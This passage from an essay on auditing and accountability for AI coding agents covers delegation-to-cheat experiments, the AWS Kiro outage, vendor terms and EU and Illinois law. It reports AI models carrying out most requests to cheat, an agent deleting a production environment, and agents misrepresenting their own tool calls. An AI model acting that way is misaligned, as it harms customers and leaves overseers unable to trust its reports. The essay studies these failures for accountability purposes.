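- by examples, choosing a honest, partly dishonest or wholly dishonest set of past reports to train it on
- by a goal, setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

In the first experiment, which had 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting, about 75% were honest when they gave rules, 50% when they gave examples and 15% when they set goals. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same.

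Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of explicitly telling a machine to cheat. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to state that a one should be reported as a six, while a participant using the dial can ask for profit and leave the method to the machine.

The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. Only participants who set the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest, and a single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of these categories. The results may not carry over to coding agents, because participants could earn at most 60 cents and engineers don't use a dial to instruct agents.

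In a further experiment, closer to how people use agents, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words for both a machine and a human agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. That share is about the same as when people specified rules and far lower than when they specified goals. Writing in ordinary language therefore does not seem to encourage cheating much in itself. People cheated most when they could request a result without describing how to get it.

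When an employee objects to an instruction, the objection is evidence that something was wrong with it. If an AI agent obeys without objecting, an auditor has only the instruction to go on. In this experiment and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of them now old, so current agents may behave differently.

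### Whether a vague instruction exposes its author

Suppose a shop manager tells an agent that handles complaints to "get refunds below 3% this month", and the agent starts rejecting valid claims. The log contains his exact words, which include nothing about rejecting valid claims.

The log is his best defence if the forum asks whether he ordered the rejections, but it is the best evidence against him if the forum asks whether he took reasonable care in setting a target that the agent could meet by cheating customers. Before anything goes wrong, the shop should decide which question it will ask. A sensible rule is to hold whoever sets a goal responsible for the foreseeable ways of reaching it.

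Some evidence suggests that vague wording hides a writer's intent less well than the writer hopes. Outside raters in a study by Köbis and colleagues classed 40% of the written instructions as dishonest, while the people who wrote them classed 25% that way. Most of the difference came from partial cheating, which the raters saw in 25% of the instructions and the writers in 10%. Neither set of figures can be taken as the true rate, because writers may be lenient with themselves and raters can find intentions that were never there.

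The manager's next actions often reveal more than the instruction. He may have seen a summary of rejected claims and said nothing, or answered the agent's question about doubtful cases with "just hit the number". One loose instruction could be an accident, but thirty with the same result would be hard to explain that way.

To measure how explicitly users ask for harmful actions, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action and one for the severity of the harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4%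 of those in auto mode.

This method gives a weaker comparison of the two modes than the experiment with testers, because people choose their own mode and those who prefer manual approval may be doing riskier work. It is still useful to an auditor because it separates an agent that overstepped from one that did something harmful because its user told it to. Some manually approved sessions are harder to classify because a person may have approved a harmful action they never asked for, and the record will show both the approval and the lack of a request.

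A company that copies the method should have someone grade the instruction before seeing what the agent did, because "tidy this up" starts to look reckless once the grader knows that the agent deleted a database.

### Whether being recorded improves conduct

A company can hold people accountable for outcomes, such as whether customers were charged twice, or for the process they used to reach a decision. The choice affects how recording changes people's behavior.

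Outcomes are a poor measure of an approver. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading has an 82% chance (0.999^200) of getting through 200 requests without an incident. Rewarding approvers for good outcomes would therefore mostly reward fast approval. Similarly, the PCAOB says an auditor cannot infer that a financial control works merely because no errors turned up, and has to test the control directly.

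Judging people on their process is fairer, provided the company chooses a meaningful measure. If it measures how long approval prompts stay on the screen, people will learn to wait before clicking. Refusing a dangerous command planted as a test is much harder to fake.

None of the experiments above compared people who knew that others would review their instructions with people who did not, so they give only indirect evidence about whether recording makes people behave better. The 95% honesty rate in the die game is mildly encouraging, because participants saw the rolls on a computer screen instead of rolling a die in private, and Köbis and colleagues note that this version tends to make people more honest. But only about 15% of participants who used the goal dial were honest, even though they saw their rolls on the same kind of screen. Being observable may discourage people from lying explicitly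 more than it discourages them from giving conveniently vague instructions.

Knowing that someone was evaluating them did not make Anthropic's testers read the one prompt that mattered. People who know only that "everything is logged" are in a similar position. Telling staff which decisions the shop reviews and what a good decision looks like would probably help more.

Recording also gives people a reason to write instructions with an auditor in mind. An engineer might begin every task with "follow all company policies and avoid any harm to customers". This takes little effort and will look good after an incident, but it may not do much for customers. Köbis and colleagues tested warnings added to dishonest instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness worked less well than an explicit ban, placed after the user's request, on misreporting die rolls. The older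 models in that experiment may not be representative, but an auditor should still give little weight to a sentence that appears in every session. Some defensive wording is welcome, such as "Do not touch the payment code", which protects both the engineer and the customers.

People can also keep the revealing part out of the record. The manager could explain the refund target over lunch, or an engineer could try a doubtful idea with an agent on a personal account and paste in the result. Nobody can count unrecorded conversations, but developers already avoid controls that slow them down. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. If staff expect a manager to read every clumsy prompt, more of them will write those prompts where the company doesn't record them.

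A company can look for conversations missing from its records by checking for releases with no matching session and for large changes pasted in all at once. Fewer conversations will go missing if people can correct a bad instruction without being punished for writing it.

### Blame on the last person to click

A complete log can still lead to an unfair judgment. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for an accident with an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

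At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the relevant tank, and the operators were relying on a misleading reading from another tank. Press coverage focused on human error. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, much of the American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. The trouble began when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on that plane.

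The closest parallel to an audit log is the footage from inside the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It showed the safety driver glancing down before the crash, and once it was public, coverage soon began to treat her as the cause. Two months later, a preliminary report by US investigators said that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking that might have prevented the collision had been switched off. The report also criticised the driver for not braking in time. A few seconds of video showed her lapse, but nobody had comparable footage of the decision to switch off automatic braking.

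Elish does not claim that this always happens. After the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Her argument is based on a few well-known accidents and is about whom the public blames, mainly in the United States, not who is legally liable.

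In the sofa case, the colleague's approval is the easiest entry to find and understand, because it has a name and a time and comes just before the harm. The session may not include the manager who pressed for faster releases or whoever decided that approvers would see the agent's summary instead of the code. A two-sided record that covers only the people nearest to the agent could therefore make a crumple zone more likely.

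*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) offers a better test, arguing that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The database administrator who approved the deletion of old baskets clearly had both, because she had the exact command and the row count in front of her and the agent could not proceed without her. If the colleague who approved the payment release saw only a two-line summary at the end of a day with 60 other prompts, and had no authority to delay a release, they had far less control, whatever responsibility the provider's terms assign to users.

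The approval studies support sharing the blame more widely. When 86% of testers approve a dangerous command, a person who approves one is behaving like most people, and punishing that person is unlikely to change the rate. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing people the history and consequences of an action cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%. So whoever chooses what approvers see strongly influences what they approve. The record should also include that choice and who made it, so that an investigator can trace an approval back to the person who designed the approval request.

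## Who holds the record and who can act on it

An investigator can trace an approval back to the person who designed the request only if the company shares its records. The furniture shop owns its logs, its staff write its incident reports, and its managers decide who reads them. A dispute at Amazon shows how little outsiders can establish when the company involved doesn't share its records.

### The dispute over the AWS interruption

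In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, broke down. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent was involved. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

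The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers running them, and that these engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that three employees described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants.

In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

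Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So it seems there was a second event, and the disagreement is about where in the company it happened.

The newspaper's sources described what the agent did in December, and Amazon explained why the agent was able to do it, so both accounts could be true. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

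AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools*. Readers therefore have to weigh the accounts of anonymous employees against that of a company that sells Kiro. Some of those employees may resent the company's reported target of having 80% of developers use AI every week. Amazon provided and deployed the agent, employed the "user" it blamed, and held the record that could have cleared that person.

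AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation, but a company might well add a second reviewer after a purely human mistake. The change is consistent with the employees' claim that nobody had to give a second approval in December.

Companies have good reasons to keep internal reviews private. Engineers who expect to read their words in a newspaper will probably write less frankly about their mistakes. But Amazon could have let an outsider read the review in confidence and confirm a few facts. OpenAI did this with METR, though it limited what the investigators could ask and publish.

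### What the missing records could settle

Most of the open questions are about facts that ordinary records would contain:

| Open question | Record that would help answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Did Kiro choose the deletion, or did an engineer ask for it? | The session, with the engineer's request, Kiro's proposals and its tool calls |
| Did anyone approve the deletion? | Kiro's permission settings, and any prompt and answer |
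| Who gave the engineer such broad permissions, and when? | The change history of the access role |
| Did AWS normally require a second approval? | The rules in force in December, and any exceptions |
| How long did the interruption last? | Cost Explorer's monitoring data |
| Did the second event happen at AWS? | Its incident report, and the name of the team that ran the system |

The change history probably matters most to the engineer. Amazon's statement attributes a misconfigured role to "user error" but doesn't identify who configured it. If an administrator set it up that way months earlier, the engineer was using access that the administrator had granted by mistake.

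Even if Amazon published everything, and the records confirmed that the role was too broad and that Kiro deleted the environment without anyone asking it to, they wouldn't settle whether the error was the user's or the AI's. The interruption had two causes, since either a narrower role or a less destructive repair by the agent would have prevented it.

Who is to blame depends on what each party owed the others. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, which would put much of the blame on whoever manages access at AWS. Someone else might blame Kiro's developers for an agent that deletes a live system to repair it, or the managers who pushed for wider use of AI. A log can show what these people did, but a forum also needs a standard of care to judge them by.

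A person with the same access *could* have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show a person would have been as likely to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. An auditor could test that part of its defence by finding out how many production changes agents and people each made and how many outages each caused. If agents made 20,000 changes and caused 4 outages while people made 80,000 and caused 8, people would have caused more outages, but the agents' rate would be twice as high. With only 12 outages, though, there would be about a 21% chance of agents causing at least 4 even if the true rates were equal. Amazon may have such counts, but outsiders don't.

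The problem of choosing a cause came up again in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's count of four serious incidents in a week. Amazon replied that only one involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, Amazon explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon decided which of several failures to call the cause. The engineer could have checked the advice, the tool could have flagged the page's age, and somebody could have updated the page.

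Nolan describes the deletion of a reference to AI from an internal document about the outages. This could have been an honest correction, since Amazon says the Financial Times later corrected some of its own claims, or it could have been an attempt to hide something. If the document's history recorded who made the edit and why, a reader with access to that history would have a better chance of telling which.

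### Responsibility without the evidence

The shop is in a weaker position than Amazon because it doesn't make the agent it uses. Treude found that providers' terms make users responsible for what agents produce, and the details show how much of the cost this can shift:

- GitHub requires Copilot users to make sure that suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.
- Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover the provider's losses from certain claims. Replit's version extends to any loss it incurs as a result of the user's use of its platform.
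- Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater.
- OpenAI covers some claims about output for business customers, but not if the customer disabled or ignored its filtering and safety features.

Treude read the terms as they stood in February 2026. Some were consumer terms, and a large company can often negotiate better ones. But an engineer who uses a cheap personal plan at work could cause far more than $100 of damage with one bad change to a payment system.

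These terms assume that users check the output. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Treude adds that developers may see these duties only when they open an account, because products rarely remind them later.

A user who wants to dispute responsibility needs evidence that is spread across several organisations:

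| Evidence | Who is likely to hold it |
| --- | --- |
| The engineer's request and the approvals | The deployer, if it turned on logging, and perhaps the provider |
| The exact model, and any recent change to it or to the provider's system prompt | The provider |
| Whether safety features were on | The deployer, the provider or both |
| What happened in the database | The deployer or its cloud host |
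| Whether other customers had the same failure | The provider |
| The four payments | The shop, the payment company and the customer's bank |

The provider's knowledge of other customers is especially hard to replace. If the same model had resent payments at 30 other shops, the engineer's wording would look much less important. The shop cannot learn about those other cases from its own log, however complete it is.

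Treude wants tools that record prompts, tool calls and model versions, so that users can realistically meet the duties the terms impose. A deployer can do much of this itself, but a contract would have to cover the rest. The shop could ask its provider to notify it when the model changes, keep session data during a dispute, and disclose known failures of the same kind. The shop should also log its safety settings for every session, since it may have to prove that a filter was on.

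### Whether an agent can answer for itself

Under the terms, the agent is a tool, and people are accountable for what it does. This is the simplest answer to whether an agent can be accountable. Consequences are then easy to arrange, since the shop can refund the customer, the engineer can lose a bonus, and the provider can lose a contract.

Finding the right person is harder. The engineer asked the agent to stop the timeouts, not to resend payments. Cranefield and Oren describe a proposal by other researchers that members of an organisation should be accountable only for goals they have explicitly accepted. If the shop applied that rule to its staff, there might be nobody accountable for a step the agent chose on its own. Providers' terms close this gap by making the user responsible in advance for everything the agent does, which is clear but can be unfair.

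Cranefield and Oren argue that agents could also be *actors* that give accounts and demand them. In their fictional earthquake example, a supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle missing from its map and delivers its supplies hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot answers that its rules allow this only when its map is at least a day old, and the map was only two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour, sends another aircraft with supplies, and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. Several drones then fail, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

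The robot and the operator both have to explain themselves, and the instructions each followed or gave matter as much as their actions. But the consequences are new rules and a relief delivery, and the robot faces nothing it would have reason to avoid.

Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. The threat of sanctions might work on an agent that plans ahead and carries its losses from one task to the next. Today's coding agents, however, usually start a new session with only the memory that the harness supplies. The prospect of losing access next month can affect such an agent only through its training or through text it is given.

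They would also have the agent store the evidence of its own work and choose what to present. An agent can reasonably write the first draft of an explanation, but it shouldn't control the evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, agents misrepresented some of their own tool calls.

In the third view, the agent is a partner that holds *users* to norms. Lange and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that its help should depend on how the user behaves. Its response would be proportionate to the offence, usually starting mild and becoming stronger for serious or repeated violations. They say researchers still need to work out when such responses are appropriate.

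Suppose the engineer tells the agent to skip the payments team's review. The agent could remind her of the rule and refuse to release the change. The refusal is a real consequence, because she can't release the fix that night, but it is a weak one if she can open another session, switch to another agent or delete the rule. Since the rule came from the shop, the agent is enforcing the shop's judgement more than its own.

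Lange and colleagues deliberately leave out developers' accountability and legal liability, so their framework doesn't address who refunds the customer. Refusals are still useful to an auditor, because if the agent objects and the engineer insists, the log shows that she had a warning.

### Retraining, lost access and the right to object

The shop might respond to the double charges by removing the agent's access to payment code, or the provider might retrain the model. Either would count as a consequence in Bovens's broad sense, whether or not the agent minded.

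When the agent loses access, the shop's engineers have to do the payment work themselves and the customer still needs her money back, so it would be misleading to call this punishing the agent. The shop can withdraw access in minutes, but only the provider can retrain the model. Retraining changes the model for all the provider's other customers too, and the shop may never learn whether it happened.

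Cranefield and Oren warn that remedies tend to accumulate into bureaucracy. After the double charges, a nervous manager might demand three approvals for every change to the website. Keeping the agent out of payment code would address the problem without affecting the rest of the work.

If an agent can lose access because of a record, somebody should be able to challenge that record. The agent's later statements are weak evidence, and its session may have ended long before the inquiry. The engineer may have an interest in blaming the agent. The provider has a reason to defend its product, but often the easiest way to do that is to blame the user, as Amazon did with Kiro.

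The shop could assign one reviewer to argue that the agent followed its instructions. The reviewer would need the full instruction record and permission to rerun the task. This would be worthwhile even if agents have no interests of their own. If the shop wrongly concludes that the agent ignored the payment rule, it may never discover that the harness failed to load the rule, and the next agent will make the same mistake.

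### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 of the text adopted in 2024 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A deployer may therefore have no duty to keep a session log that only the provider can access.

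Article 12 states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, whose logs must name the people who verified the results. For other systems, it does not specifically require logs to record the user's request or a person's approval.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before they were due to start. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

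Much of the guidance written before the change still gives 2 August 2026. That date is now wrong for high-risk logging but still correct for the Act's transparency duties under Article 50, as the law firm Cobalt points out. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 months for stand-alone uses and 12 months for products, so the old date for products was August 2027.

A general coding agent probably won't be high-risk even then. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Fixing a furniture shop's checkout falls outside the stand-alone high-risk areas listed in itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment,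 employee evaluation and access to education.

Whether an agent is high-risk could depend on its use. An agent might be high-risk if its provider sells it as a safety component for a power grid. If a coding agent writes software that screens job applicants, the software could be high-risk even if the agent is not.

The shop's audit could raise the same issue if it uses a model to read engineers' prompts and score their performance, because that model may count as a system for evaluating employees. The shop could then have logging duties for that model but not for the agent that charged a customer four times.

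Six months of records would have been enough for the Medicare case, but perhaps not for the January incident that Anthropic disclosed in September. A deployer should keep records for at least six months, even where the law doesn't require it to keep any.

### Auditing a provider and auditing a deployer

Several recent measures call for outside auditors, but mostly to examine the companies that develop AI models. Illinois has gone furthest among US states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

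Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws that rely mainly on developers' own documents. An outside audit should make it harder for a developer to overstate its safeguards. But the developer still hires the auditor, so the doubt about METR's independence from OpenAI applies too.

The Illinois audits are about catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A developer could pass its audit while the shop's agent releases payment code without a review. But the developer's safety framework must cover risks from its internal use of its own models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so an auditor might have reason to ask how the developer supervises its own coding agents.

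The version of California's AB 1405 that legislators considered in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, not including Amazon, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Would it make the shop audit its agent? |
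| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Usually not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | A yearly independent audit | No |
| California AB 1405, 2025 version | AI auditors | Enrolment and a channel for complaints | No |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls and an external auditor | No |

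The shop must still follow EU rules on consumer protection, product safety and personal data, which the AI Act leaves in place. The sofa customer would probably rely on consumer or payment law to get her money back. The shop's bank or a large customer can also require an audit of the shop's agents as a condition of doing business. The contract should settle who chooses the auditor, which sessions the auditor can see, and whether the shop can stop the auditor from reporting the findings.

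### Employees' privacy

An instruction record is also a detailed record of people at work. An engineer might tell an agent that she is ill, complain about her manager or ask a question she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. Even her ordinary prompts show when she works and how often she changes her mind.

The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force and allows member states to give workers stronger protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer generally needs a specific and lawful purpose for collecting personal data. It should collect no more than it needs and keep the data no longer than necessary. Employers can rarely rely on staff consent, because employees can't easily refuse.

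The shop should decide in advance whether the record is for investigating incidents or appraising staff. If it chooses incidents, a manager shouldn't browse the record before a pay review. The shop can enforce this by requiring a stated reason for each search, logging who searched, and letting employees see the searches that concerned them.

Employees also need access for their own defence. European law generally gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, but a request made after an incident can only produce what the employer has kept. Sending the approver a signed copy of each approval at the time, including what was on the screen, would be safer. With such a copy, the colleague who approved the payment release could disprove a false claim by the shop that the screen had shown a warning about double charges. Copies that contain customer data or passwords would need the same filtering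 as the main record.

### Prompts as evidence in court

A lawsuit can give an outsider access to records that the shop would not share voluntarily. In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including electronic ones, unless a protection such as legal privilege applies. These documents could include an engineer's prompts to a coding agent. Courts in other countries often allow only narrower demands.

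Providers can receive such orders too. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for several months. It affected the data of people who had deleted their conversations, even though they were not parties to the case. The shop should therefore find out what its provider stores, because the provider may still have a copy of a prompt after the shop deletes its own.

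Once a company expects a lawsuit, US federal rules require it to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it doesn't, and the lost records cannot be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the court can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to keep the other side from using them. Routine deletion before anyone expects a dispute is usually lawful, unless another rule requires the company to keep the data.

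This gives a company a reason to keep less than an auditor would want. The shop might keep approvals for years because they show which colleague said yes, but delete conversations after 30 days because they might show that a manager demanded a release the same day. Both retention periods could look routine. An auditor should ask who chose them and when, and whether the shop's lawyers asked for the shorter one.
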